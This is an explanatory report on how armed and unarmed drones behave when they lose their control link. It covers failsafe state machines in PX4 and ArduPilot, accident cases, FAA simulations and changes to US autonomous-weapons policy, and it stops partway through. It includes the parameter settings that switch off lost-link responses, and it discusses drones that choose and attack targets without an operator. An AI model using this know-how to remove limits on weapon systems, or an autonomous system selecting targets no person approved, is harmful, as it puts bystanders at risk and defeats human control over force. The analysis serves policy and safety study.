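# What Unmanned Military Systems Do When They Lose Their Communications Link: Software Limits and Human Decisions

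## What happens when an unmanned vehicle loses its link, and which decisions are at stake?

Unmanned military vehicles are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground robots that carry no crew. Most depend on a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries an operator's commands to the vehicle and its data back. When that link has been absent or unusable for longer than a set time, the vehicle is in link loss and follows instructions that people wrote earlier. For a surveillance aircraft, these instructions mostly concern where to fly, but for an armed one they also cover whether it may attack while nobody can reach it.

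Suppose an armed drone is a thousand kilometres from its crew and a minute away from striking a truck when its link drops. People have already made several judgements about the strike. Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot* describes the procedure for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that US crews fly from Nevada. The pilot reports a valid target to a controller who works with the troops on the ground. The ground commander weighs the target with a specialist who estimates the harm to bystanders and a military lawyer who checks the strike against the law of armed conflict. The commander then seeks approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command. Those judgements still stand when the link fails, but the crew can no longer revise them.

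Designers can give the software six broad instructions for that minute.

| Instruction to the software | What becomes of the crew's decision to strike |
|---|---|
| Go home (return) | The strike does not happen; another attempt needs another decision |
| Wait for the link (loiter) | The decision stays open until contact resumes or fuel runs low |
| Break off the attack (abort) | The strike does not happen, and after self-destruction this drone can never carry it out |
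| Continue along the planned route without attacking | The decision stays open, though the drone may leave the truck behind |
| Finish the attack on the truck | The drone carries out the decision, and the crew cannot call it off |
| Look for something else to attack | The crew's decision no longer governs; no person has chosen the new target |

### How a control link fails

As Fern, Rorie and Shively explain in *UAS Contingency Management*, an air-traffic simulation study from NASA's Ames Research Center, an uplink carries commands from the ground station to the aircraft, and a downlink returns telemetry, the aircraft's reports on its own position and condition. Losing either can break the link. An operator who loses only the uplink may still see the target on a screen but be unable to intervene.

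CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as causes of link loss, alongside electronic warfare. A hill or the horizon blocks a direct radio signal, so long-range aircraft relay theirs through satellites, which adds equipment that can fail. Some losses are never explained. In September 2017, a crew lost its satellite link to an MQ-1B Predator, an older and smaller armed drone, about 16 hours into a mission and could not restore it. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that the Air Force attributed the loss to "unknown reasons" and still did not know where the aircraft was sixteen months after the flight.

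Jamming is radio interference intended to block a control link or satellite navigation, and in Ukraine it has made link loss routine. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera, are highly vulnerable to jamming. According to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, once jamming cuts the link, the pilot cannot guide the drone along its final approach and the weapon is useless. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* gives estimates of 15 to 25 kilometres, on each side of the front, for the depth of the zone where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming regularly cuts operators' links within that zone.

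*AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises US forces to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. Cantwell (2021), a US Air Force general who commanded NATO's RQ-4D surveillance aircraft, likewise tells pilots in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* to assume that the link will drop, "normally at the most inopportune time".

Losing satellite navigation is a different fault from losing the control link, although a jammer can cause both. Satellite navigation gives a vehicle its position, and the control link carries its orders. Cantwell counts these as the two most important data links on the RQ-4D. The aircraft's own sensors keep it safely in the air with little help from a pilot, but it needs a person, and therefore a link, to avoid borders and threats and to manage fuel. A vehicle that loses only its control link can usually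 still find its way home. If it loses only satellite navigation, an operator may be able to steer it by camera. If it loses both, it may be unable to follow an instruction to return, because it has no dependable estimate of its position. Writers at the Modern War Institute therefore want weapons to carry rules for continuing, rerouting, waiting or engaging when navigation and connectivity are both degraded.

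### Return, loiter and abort

Fail-safe behaviour is what software does by itself when a specified fault, such as link loss, occurs. Returning means travelling back to a stored location, usually the launch point or a point where the operator can regain contact. Loitering means holding at or circling a location while waiting for the link to come back. Aborting means breaking off an attack or task already under way by diverting, landing, disarming or self-destructing. The lost-link plan is the route and set of actions stored on board for use after link loss, with timers that start each step.

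Plans often combine these actions. The digital-rights group EFF published a procedure for the RQ-7B, a small surveillance drone. It sends the aircraft to a holding point over a place where it can safely ditch. If an hour passes without contact, a flight termination system brings it down. Delays vary widely. Fern and colleagues modelled procedures then in use. In one, the drone turned for home a minute after losing its link, in another it waited eight minutes, and in a third it kept to its planned course.

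A vehicle that loses its link follows the last plan its crew gave it, even if that plan is out of date. Cantwell gives the example of an aircraft that is instructed to hold for three hours and then go home but has fuel for only two. It will circle until the engine stops. If bad weather moves into the holding area or an enemy brings up an anti-aircraft missile, the crew has to change the plan before the link is lost.

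An aircraft with a plan for losing its link may still not follow it. In April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station and crashed before getting back to base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Fern and colleagues cite an unmanned Fire Scout helicopter that flew into restricted airspace around Washington in 2010.

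### Three degrees of continuation

A vehicle may also carry on without a link, which can mean three different things: continuing its journey, finishing an attack on an approved target, or selecting a new target. Much of the public argument goes wrong by confusing them. An approved target is a target, or specific group of targets, that an authorised person selected before the link failed. Each of the three is a separate action permission, meaning an action that the software may currently carry out without fresh human input. A military can grant one and withhold the others.

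Continuing the journey involves no use of force. A reconnaissance drone can complete its route and bring its pictures home without targeting anyone, though it may cause problems for other aircraft on the way.

Unmanned weapons already commonly finish an attack after losing their link. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a weapon that can wait in the air over an area before it attacks. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after the data connection dropped, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an analysis in the online law and security forum Just Security. Operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. In Ukraine, the Lieber Institute reports, human control often ends when the drone locks on to its target, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres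 an hour covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds. The crew cannot intervene in those seconds, but it chose the target very recently.

Evidence that unmanned vehicles can select new targets without an operator is uneven. The oldest and clearest case is the Israeli Harpy, which since the early 1990s has been able to detect and attack radar transmitters without an operator choosing the specific radar. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya with no data connection to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as autonomous targeting, but the manufacturer disputes that. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets alone. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says in the same passage that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from route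 planning to strike by itself.

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes ten drones that cut their own link, searched for targets and struck with no human input into the final decision. The account comes from one Ukrainian defence-industry figure, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, which is weak evidence for so large a claim. Drones in Ukraine routinely fly without a constant link, so the significant change, as the journal correctly identifies, would be drones choosing whom to kill without one.

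The main distinction in US policy is the same. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

Neither definition includes a communications link as a criterion. A missile that homes on a ship selected by the launch crew is therefore semi-autonomous even if nobody can contact it after launch, while a defensive gun that picks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and ready to override it.

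The line between finishing an attack and selecting a target is less clear when the operator has approved a group of targets. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones could then adjust their flight after losing the signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. The software is finishing an attack if the group is four particular bombers on one apron, but it is doing most of the selecting if the group is any aircraft on a large airfield.

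### How a limit can preserve a human decision

Limits on what an unmanned vehicle does when it loses its link can keep decisions about force with people in three ways, though each can go wrong. The vehicle can carry out a decision that people have already made, postpone a decision until contact returns, or cancel an action that nobody can now reconsider.

Carrying out the crew's decision is usually the most faithful course for a few seconds after the link is lost, but an approval can become outdated. In the truck example, the crew judged that the truck was a valid target and that the likely harm to bystanders was acceptable. The truck will be the same truck in five minutes, but the estimate of harm holds only for the street as the crew last saw it, and it is worthless if a bus pulls in alongside. Software that keeps a camera fixed on the truck does not redo that estimate.

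Sometimes the target changes before the drones reach it. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. This raises the question of whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, so searching for its members starts to look like selecting new targets. If the swarm then hits something it should not have, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack is responsible. Limiting the search to a set area helps only somewhat, since other vehicles may be inside it.

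Postponement avoids acting on old information for as long as the vehicle can wait. But a targeted truck can drive away meanwhile, and an aircraft circling near the front is easy to find and shoot at. If the link does not return before fuel runs low, the postponed action is in effect cancelled, even though the crew meant to keep the decision open.

Cancelling the attack best protects anyone who has entered the target area since the crew last saw it, but it can also defeat the commander's intent. If the truck is carrying rockets to a launch site, the commander may have foreseen the jamming and decided that the strike should go ahead anyway. Aborting would then override a considered human decision, even though the abort is meant to protect human decisions. A rule alone cannot resolve this, because the right course depends on how fast the scene is changing and how important the strike is. But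 a commander can judge both before launch, and an instruction given then about what to do after link loss is also a human decision.

### Safety limits and limits on force

Many link-loss rules are safety limits, which protect people on the ground and other traffic from the vehicle itself. They are separate from limits on force, which govern whether the vehicle may use its weapons and against what.

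On 22 August 2023, the ground station lost its uplink to a Reaper three seconds after the aircraft touched down at Kanoya Air Base in Japan. As designed, the software applied full power and took the aircraft back into the air to get it away from the ground, people and buildings until the crew could regain contact. The uplink returned six seconds after lift-off, and the engine dropped to the setting of the pilot's throttle lever, which was still at idle. The aircraft stalled and crashed onto the runway. Nobody was hurt, and the loss came to $21.5 million. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to the lost uplink and to the crew's failure to match the throttle to what the aircraft was doing.

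Flights near borders also need safety limits. In September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper over Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, so the Air Force sent an F-15E fighter to bring it down before it crossed the border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. The fighter's missile disabled the engine, and the controller regained the link at the last minute and steered the aircraft into a mountainside. Cantwell's solution for flights near a border is to switch off the backup links deliberately. The RQ-4D flies at 350 knots and can need a turning radius of more than five miles, so it may cross the border while searching for another connection. Without backups, it starts its lost-link plan, an immediate turn away, as soon as it loses the main link.

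It is uncertain how much the choice of link-loss procedure affects other traffic. Fern and colleagues had twelve retired controllers manage a busy Southern California sector containing one drone, and found no significant difference in safe separation or workload between the link-loss procedures and normal flight. With so few participants and only one drone at a time, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

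A weapon can satisfy every safety limit without satisfying any limit on force. A loitering munition might keep clear of airliners, stay inside its assigned area and destroy itself when its battery runs low, yet still pick its own targets. Conversely, a drone with its weapons locked can stray across a border. The two kinds of limit can also conflict. Flight termination protects other aircraft by bringing the drone down, but if the drone is carrying a warhead, someone needs to have considered beforehand what is on the ground below.

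## How is the response to a lost link written in software?

A set of timers and rules, which engineers call a state machine, decides when a vehicle starts to follow the route in its lost-link plan. The vehicle is always in one of a fixed number of modes, such as flying its mission, holding or returning, and each rule specifies the event that moves it from one mode to another. Military manufacturers seldom publish their state machines, but PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* (GCS stands for ground control station) document two open-source autopilot programs that fly many small drones. The programs' settings show the choices any designer has to make.

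### From the last message to link loss

A ground station sends the vehicle a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, typically once a second. Each heartbeat that arrives shows that the link works and restarts a timer in the autopilot. If the timer passes a set limit, the timeout, the software declares the link lost. ArduPilot's default timeout for multicopters, drones that hover on several rotors, is 5 seconds. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a page from the manual of a small tactical drone, gives a default of 60 seconds.

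This test is crude because the autopilot cannot tell why heartbeats have stopped. ArduPilot lists several possible causes: the operator switches off the ground station, the drone flies out of range, a radio loses power or a wire comes loose. Jamming has the same effect. The autopilot responds to all of these in the same way. It also checks only the uplink. If the downlink alone fails, heartbeats keep arriving and the drone carries on, although its operator may be looking at a blank screen. If no ground station has ever connected, the rule stays inactive whatever its settings, so a drone that takes off without a link can fly its whole mission without triggering any response to link loss.

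A short timeout makes the vehicle abandon its task whenever the signal drops briefly, while a long one lets it travel further on old orders. At 350 knots, the speed Cantwell gives for the RQ-4D, an aircraft covers about 900 metres in 5 seconds and nearly 11 kilometres in 60. A long timeout is worse when a pilot is steering by hand, because the autopilot keeps applying the last position of the control sticks until the timer runs out. The PX4 documentation warns operators to keep this timeout short.

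After the timeout, many systems add a grace period. For most faults, PX4 first holds the vehicle in place for a set number of seconds, with a multicopter hovering and an aeroplane circling. During the hold, the operator has time to notice the fault and can override the response by selecting another flight mode, but not by moving the sticks alone. Operators can lengthen the hold for long flights, where the signal may be intermittent, or set it to zero. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a similar arrangement for fixed-wing aircraft. A fault in the pilot's radio link first counts as "short". If it lasts beyond a second timer, it becomes "long", and by default the aircraft returns to its launch point.

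### Choosing the response

PX4 lets the operator choose how a drone responds to a lost data link: it can do nothing, hold, return, land, stop its motors or terminate the flight. Termination switches off the flight controllers and moves every output to a preset position, which can release a parachute. ArduPilot has similar options for multicopters, plus a return in which the drone retraces its outward path.

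The chosen response may be impossible, so the software must have a substitute. ArduPilot, for example, lands a drone on the spot if its satellite position is unusable. The response also depends on what the drone was doing when it lost the link. If it has landed but its motors are still armed, the software disarms them instead of sending it home. Operators can also set the software to let a drone that is already landing finish its descent.

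If someone enters an undefined value for ArduPilot's lost-link setting, such as 99, the drone behaves as though the setting were "always return", so a typing error of this kind does not turn off the lost-link response.

### One setting can remove the limit

An operator can also switch the response off by setting ArduPilot's parameter FS_GCS_ENABLE to 0, or PX4's NAV_DLL_ACT to "Disabled". The drone then ignores the loss of its data link. Neither change requires new software. Skydio's parameter list for the X10D, a small reconnaissance drone sold to armed forces, describes the same PX4-style setting, with 0 for disabled and 2 for return. Return was the listed default, and the company has since replaced the parameter. On the DeltaQuad drone, the standard menu offers only return and disabled. Holding, landing and termination appear only in an advanced mode.

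The main setting can also be misleading because exceptions to it may be stored elsewhere. PX4 has a separate parameter that lists flight modes in which the drone ignores a lost data link. ArduPilot has an option to continue an automatic mission, which used to be a value of the main setting. If someone enters that old value in version 4.0 or later of the multicopter software, the software stores "always return" in the main setting and records the exception in a second parameter. An inspector who read only the main setting would wrongly expect the drone to return instead of continuing its mission.

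The DeltaQuad manual gives return after 60 seconds as the default response to a lost link, but warns that a drone flying a planned mission will by default continue it. The manufacturer chose this because crews expect to lose contact on missions flown with the drone's "stealth switch" on. The return therefore applies to a drone that is not executing a mission plan, such as one its pilot has paused in the air. If the operator has disabled the return too, a paused drone that loses its link circles until contact resumes or its battery runs low. The manual also notes that many local laws require the return setting.

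By contrast, PX4 turns flight termination off by default, and enabling it requires changing a "circuit breaker" parameter from 121212 to 0. The designers guarded against dropping a drone out of the sky by accident but left the return setting easy to disable. Those priorities are sensible for a hobbyist or a survey company. A military that wanted its link-loss limits to bind its own operators would have to protect the return setting at least as well as PX4 protects flight termination.

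All these settings govern movement, and neither autopilot's list of responses includes one for weapons. The options that let a mission continue allow the first of the three degrees of continuation, the journey. An engineer who mounts a warhead on such a drone has to write a separate rule about attacking, even if "always return" is turned on.

### When faults arrive together

A drone that has lost its link may also run low on battery, drift out of its permitted area or lose its position. Each fault has its own response, and the responses can conflict. PX4 resolves conflicts with a fixed ranking, from mildest to most severe: no action, warning, hold, return, land, stop the motors, terminate. When two faults call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. If losing the pilot's hand controller calls for a return and losing the ground station calls for a landing, the drone lands.

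Battery rules usually move up the same ranking of responses as the charge falls. In the most common configuration, the software issues a warning at the first level, sends the aircraft back at the second and lands it immediately at the third. The operator chooses the percentages.

For example, a quadcopter might be flying an automatic mission away from its launch point with the wind behind it. It covers 20 metres a second on the way out and 10 on the way back, and uses 2 per cent of its battery each minute. It is set to return if it loses its link, with a link timeout of 60 seconds and a grace period of 30 seconds. It is also set to give a warning when the battery falls to 25 per cent, return at 20 per cent and land at 10 per cent.

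| Time since last heartbeat | Battery | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 30% | The drone is 5 km from home and flying away |
| 60 seconds | 28% | The timeout expires 6.2 km from home, and the drone stops and hovers |
| 90 seconds | 27% | The grace period ends and the return begins |
| 150 seconds | 25% | The software sends a battery warning, which nobody receives |
| 300 seconds | 20% | The battery rule now calls for a return, which is already under way |
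| 600 seconds | 10% | The battery rule calls for a landing, which outranks the return; the drone descends 1.1 km short of home |
| 650 seconds | 8% | The drone touches down from a height of 100 metres |

If the drone had turned back at the last heartbeat, it would have been home after 500 seconds with 13 per cent of its battery left. Instead, during the 90 seconds of timeout and grace period, it flew 1.2 kilometres further out and used power hovering, which was enough to stop it getting back. The ranking also cut short a return that would probably have succeeded, with about 6 per cent left on arrival. The reserve exists because estimates of the last few per cent are unreliable, and a drone that lands under power is safer than one that falls. Whether the drone is better off landing 1.1 kilometres from home depends on what is there, which the battery rule does not take into account.

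PX4 also has a check, on by default, that starts a return when the remaining battery is only just enough to get home. The example leaves out this check, which could have turned the drone round earlier if its estimate allowed for the headwind.

There are a dozen possible faults with several settings for each, so nobody can foresee every combination by reading the manual. PX4 provides a simulator in which users can trigger faults together and see which action results. Mathematical proof can show more than these trials can.

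### Getting control back

ArduPilot does not automatically hand control back to the operator when heartbeats resume. If a multicopter was loitering when the link failed and has started for home, it keeps going home after the ground station reconnects. To resume loitering, the pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back, or send a new command from the ground station. According to ArduPilot, much the same happens with fixed-wing aircraft, where a message announces that the fault has cleared but the flight mode does not revert.

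This delay keeps the drone from swinging back and forth between its mission and the route home when the link drops and recovers every few seconds. It also requires the operator to make a deliberate choice, ideally after looking at where the drone has gone in the meantime. The Reaper crash at Kanoya, where engine control went straight back to an idle throttle lever when the uplink returned, showed the danger of an automatic handback. Restoring permission to fire is a bigger step than restoring control of the flight and needs its own conditions.

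### A ladder based on what still works

In the PX4 scheme, an operator assigns an action to each fault. A designer can also start from what the vehicle can still do. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) takes this approach, with four ranked levels of response for a hypothetical 7-kilogram drone that carries defibrillators across a city at a height of about 120 metres.

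| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| An outside service, such as communications, is temporarily unavailable | Hover |
| Communications are permanently lost, or something on board has failed, but the drone can still navigate | Return to base |
| The drone can no longer navigate but can still control its path, typically after losing both position and communications | Emergency landing at a site that the drone picks itself |
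| The drone can neither continue nor land safely | Flight termination: stop the engines and open a parachute |

The first two rungs depend on whether the loss is temporary or permanent, which the drone cannot determine. In practice the software has to use a timer instead, so it still relies on timeouts and grace periods, even if they are called something else.

The third rung matters most in war, where a jammer can block the control link and satellite navigation together. Under Guerin and colleagues' scheme, a drone that has lost both looks for a landing site nearby, so over a battlefield it may land where the enemy can capture it. PX4 has simpler rules for losing position. A fixed-wing aircraft circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the signal returns, before it tries to land. A multicopter switches to a mode that holds its height but lets it drift with the wind.

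Even an emergency landing, the last fallback, is not safe everywhere. Guerin and colleagues rated the severity of possible accidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (several deaths). A parachute lowers the rating for hitting a pedestrian from 4 to 2, but landing on a busy road stays at 5 because the drone can still cause a pile-up. They conclude that an emergency landing has to avoid roads at all costs. That requires camera software that can recognise roads, which is hard to guarantee, so they add a separate monitor to catch its mistakes.

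The last resort for a drone in trouble depends on where it is flying. In *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026) describe a planned delivery service to an offshore wind farm in the North Sea, where a drone in trouble returns home or, if it must, crashes deliberately into the water to spare workers and turbines. They rule out a deliberate crash for a drone that delivers aid after a disaster, because nobody can say in advance where it could crash without hurting people, and the relief effort may need the drone again.

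### Why crews revise the plan in flight

Large military aircraft have more elaborate plans, but these have the same weakness as a fixed battery level, because people base them on assumptions that go out of date. When an RQ-4D loses its link, Cantwell writes, it may turn, descend or change speed, and it often flies to a holding area chosen in advance. In his example of the aircraft ordered to hold for three hours on two hours of fuel, fault priority fails because no fuel rule outranks the timer that governs the hold. A small drone running PX4 with its usual battery settings would break off the hold and head home. The RQ-4D depends on its pilot to watch the fuel and update the plan throughout the flight.

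A hold time that was safe when the crew set it becomes too long as the aircraft burns fuel. The crew therefore has to keep sending corrections while the link still works, when everything appears normal and the task is easy to put off.

Some corrections cannot be stored in a route. The RQ-4D lands itself, and if it detects a possible problem with its position, approach angle or fuel balance, it abandons the landing and climbs away. Cantwell explains that pilots switch this feature off in icing conditions because the climb could take the aircraft back into the ice. If the link failed before the pilot switched it off, the aircraft would presumably still climb if it detected such a problem.

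More capable software could take over some of this work. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that simple, rigid rules may save only the aircraft, while a system that replans on board could also save the mission by weighing the remaining fuel, the available landing sites and the importance of each goal. Cantwell agrees that engineers could build an aircraft that keeps itself within borders and away from threats, but he objects that every new sensor or automatic input costs millions of dollars to develop and certify as airworthy, and that keeping a person involved is often cheaper. He also wants an aircraft without its link to be safe and effective but "most of all, predictable". An aircraft that replans on board is less predictable because its crew can no longer say exactly where it will go.

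### Why other people need to predict the response

When an unmanned aircraft loses its link, nobody can command it, so air traffic controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran two simulations of the airspace around Oakland, California, to test how well controllers do this.

The first covered arrivals and departures near the airport. In the airport part of *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), five pairs of working controllers handled half-hour traffic scenarios. Twelve scenarios included at least one drone that lost its control link, and three had no lost links. The drones' pilots could talk to the controllers throughout. Some drones continued to their planned landing, some turned back after take-off and others diverted to another airport.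 In two scenarios, the wind changed after the link failed, and the drone came in against the flow of traffic because it kept to the approach its crew had chosen from a wind forecast.

That out-of-date plan disrupted traffic more than any other procedure in the experiment. Controllers apparently held aircraft on the ground until the drone had landed, and an average of 19.9 departures took off per run, compared with 26.6 when the drone continued in with the traffic and 26.8 in normal traffic, when no drone lost its link. The statistical model gave 99 per cent confidence in the difference from the continuing drone, but only 79 per cent in the difference from normal traffic. Controllers ranked the opposite-direction landing as the hardest case, and the drone that carried on as planned as the easiest after normal traffic.

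For drones that turned back after take-off, Thompson and colleagues compared an immediate return with a return after one holding turn. Aircraft came closer together than the rules allow eight times with the immediate return and five times with the holding turn, too few to support a conclusion. Controllers found little difference between the procedures but valued knowing which to expect. The researchers therefore recommended that each airport choose its own procedure and apply it to every operator.

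In the second experiment, described in another report under the same title, Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020) studied how much warning controllers need for drones at cruising altitude. Ten active controllers each worked 14 scenarios. A drone that lost its link broadcast 7400, the transponder code for a lost link. The controller learned its new route either one or four minutes later, and the drone turned onto that route after a further two or four minutes. Either the drone's pilot read the route out over the radio, a supervisor handed it over on paper, or a computer sent it straight to the controller's screen.

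The controllers had to enter the new route into their own system so that controllers in neighbouring sectors would see it. On average they finished 63 seconds after receiving it by computer, 110 seconds after receiving it on paper and 228 seconds after hearing it from the pilot. When they had only two minutes before the drone turned, many were still typing as it changed course. Nearly all had finished within seven minutes. Thompson and colleagues advised giving controllers the route within two minutes of the link loss and allowing at least four more minutes before the drone turns.

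The typing times support that advice better than the controllers' ratings do. With the longer wait, controllers rated their own handling of the lost link slightly higher (9.0 out of 10, against 8.7) but the overall safety of the traffic slightly lower (8.4 against 8.7). No lost-link drone came too close to another aircraft in any run. The traffic may also have been too light, since some controllers said it put less pressure on them than real work can.

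These times are far longer than the autopilot defaults. A quadcopter flying below all other traffic can turn for home after five seconds without disrupting it. If a large drone among airliners turned that soon, controllers would have no time to clear its path. The researchers chose to trigger the turn at a fixed point on the route rather than after a fixed time, so that the controller knows immediately where the drone will turn and the crew can check beforehand that the new route avoids restricted areas. With a timer, the place where the drone turns depends on where it was when the link failed, and the controller may have to correct the flight plan several times.

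The earlier NASA simulation by Fern and colleagues found no measurable effect on safety or workload, even when the drone turned round after one minute. Its controllers were veterans of that sector, with an average of 25 years in approach control. The FAA had already agreed to most of the tested procedures because they caused little disruption, and no drone landed against the traffic. These controllers also preferred the drone to stay on course, with a return after eight minutes second and a return after one minute last. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Experienced controllers can handle most responses to link loss, but a few manoeuvres disrupt everyone, and controllers in both programmes preferred the drone to continue its journey.

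### Air, land and sea

An aircraft can wait for only a limited time, because an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up and a multicopter drains its battery by hovering. Other vehicles have different constraints, so QGroundControl, a program for setting up drones, changes its list of fail-safe options with the type of vehicle. For ArduPilot copters and ground rovers, it offers a simple heartbeat timeout. For planes, the trigger can also depend on signal strength or on whether the aircraft is flying an automatic mission.

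A ground vehicle that loses its link can stop and wait for hours or days, using little energy, until someone restores the link or walks out to fetch it. Stopping is therefore the natural first response, but it has risks. A robot that stops on a narrow road blocks the convoy behind it, and one that stops in view of the enemy is easy to capture.

A boat that cuts its engine still drifts with the wind and current. The international rules for preventing collisions count a drifting vessel as under way, and it remains a hazard to anyone who fails to see it. There is also usually no traffic controller at sea to clear a path for it. A lost-link plan for an unmanned vessel therefore needs collision avoidance that works without the operator, whether the vessel is returning, loitering or continuing its mission.

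Underwater vehicles normally lose contact. Seawater blocks most radio signals within a few metres, so a submerged vehicle relies on a cable or on sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so a command from 10 kilometres away takes nearly seven seconds to arrive, and acoustic links carry very little data. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* page for underwater vehicles lists five options: do nothing, send a warning, switch off the motors, hold depth or surface. Those options suit a survey vehicle working beneath its support ship. On a long naval patrol, a heartbeat timeout would end the mission minutes after the dive, and surfacing could give the vehicle away. Its designers can instead schedule times and places for it to make contact, and treat a missed contact as the fault. Between scheduled contacts, the mission plan is also the lost-link plan, so people have to decide everything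 the vehicle may do under water before it dives.

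## What do military rules require when communications fail?

Autopilot software carries out whatever lost-link plan its operators store in it, so the firmness of any limit on force depends on the authority that sets it. The main authority for the US armed forces is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new edition in January 2023. The 2012 edition contains a rule about lost communications that the 2023 edition leaves out.

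### The lost-communications rule of 2012

The rule required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets by themselves. The only exceptions were individual targets and specific target groups that an "authorized human operator" had already selected. A drone whose crew had selected a truck before the link failed could therefore still attack it.

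The word "degraded" extends the rule beyond lost links to connections that still carry some data. The directive sets no timeout, so designers decide how weak the signal must be before the rule applies. The rule restricts only selecting and engaging targets, so a drone that spots a second truck after losing its link can still film it and bring the footage back.

Although the rule used the word "must", it was not a ban. It appeared in a list of weapons that could go through the ordinary approval process. The directive's next paragraph allowed weapons outside the list if three senior officials approved them before formal development and again before fielding. In principle, a military service could have bought an armed drone designed to search for new targets when jammed, but only with those officials' approval.

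### What the 2023 edition changed

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator has not already selected | No equivalent sentence |
| Semi-autonomous weapons that can skip senior review | All, if those on unmanned platforms meet the lost-communications rule | Those "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons |
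| Limits on an engagement | A "timeframe" that matches what commanders and operators intend | A "timeframe and geographic area", plus other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to those limits | Terminate, or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing | Terminate, or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing |
| Supervised defensive weapons that can skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases and crewed platforms | Also those sited away from the base they defend, and those defending unmanned vehicles |

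The 2023 edition deleted the lost-communications rule, but a drone that starts choosing its own targets when jammed still needs approval from three senior officials. Such a drone has an autonomous mode, and the directive requires the same approval for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as for fully autonomous ones. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the revision "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, also found that the new edition did not radically change the old one.

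The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon does not fully replace the 2012 rule. The definition depends on what people intend the weapon to engage, whereas the rule covered how it would behave when it lost communications. A weapon's makers may intend it to hit only approved targets and still not have worked out what its software will do when the video feed stops. Testers had an obvious way to check compliance with the old rule, which was to cut the link and see what the weapon attacked.

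Under the 2023 edition, testers have to infer the need for that trial from more general duties. The glossary lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure, and designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But the Department of Defense defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Without the old rule, the public text leaves the handling of link loss to a judgement about acceptable risk.

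### What a weapon may do after link loss

Neither edition requires a weapon to return, loiter or abort merely because its link has failed.

Both editions leave a vehicle free to continue its journey. They exclude unarmed platforms altogether, and their limits on armed ones concern engagements.

Both also allow a weapon to finish an attack on an approved target. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon may track targets, decide when to fire, guide itself to a target and rank several targets, provided that an operator selected them. For example, if a drone loses its link after its crew has selected four particular bombers, the software may decide which to hit first and when.

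Whether the software is selecting a new target depends on how broadly the operator defined the approved target. The 2023 edition limits a "specific target group" to a discrete group, such as a particular tank formation or flotilla, and excludes general classes, such as one model of tank. An operator therefore cannot approve a model of tank before launch and treat every tank of that model the drone meets after link loss as an approved target.

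Groups that an operator defines by location are harder to classify. All the aircraft on one airfield could count as a discrete group, but aircraft come and go, and the definition does not address groups whose members change. It also does not specify when the tanks stop belonging to their formation if they scatter after the commander approves the attack but before the swarm arrives.

The rules are looser for homing munitions that lock on after launch. The seeker, the sensor that guides the weapon in, finds the target itself, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that only selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the target has driven away and another vehicle has taken its place, the seeker may lock on to that vehicle instead, and without a link the crew cannot stop the weapon. The limit depends on good timing and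 positioning by the crew, and the software may not enforce it.

### Review instead of a ban

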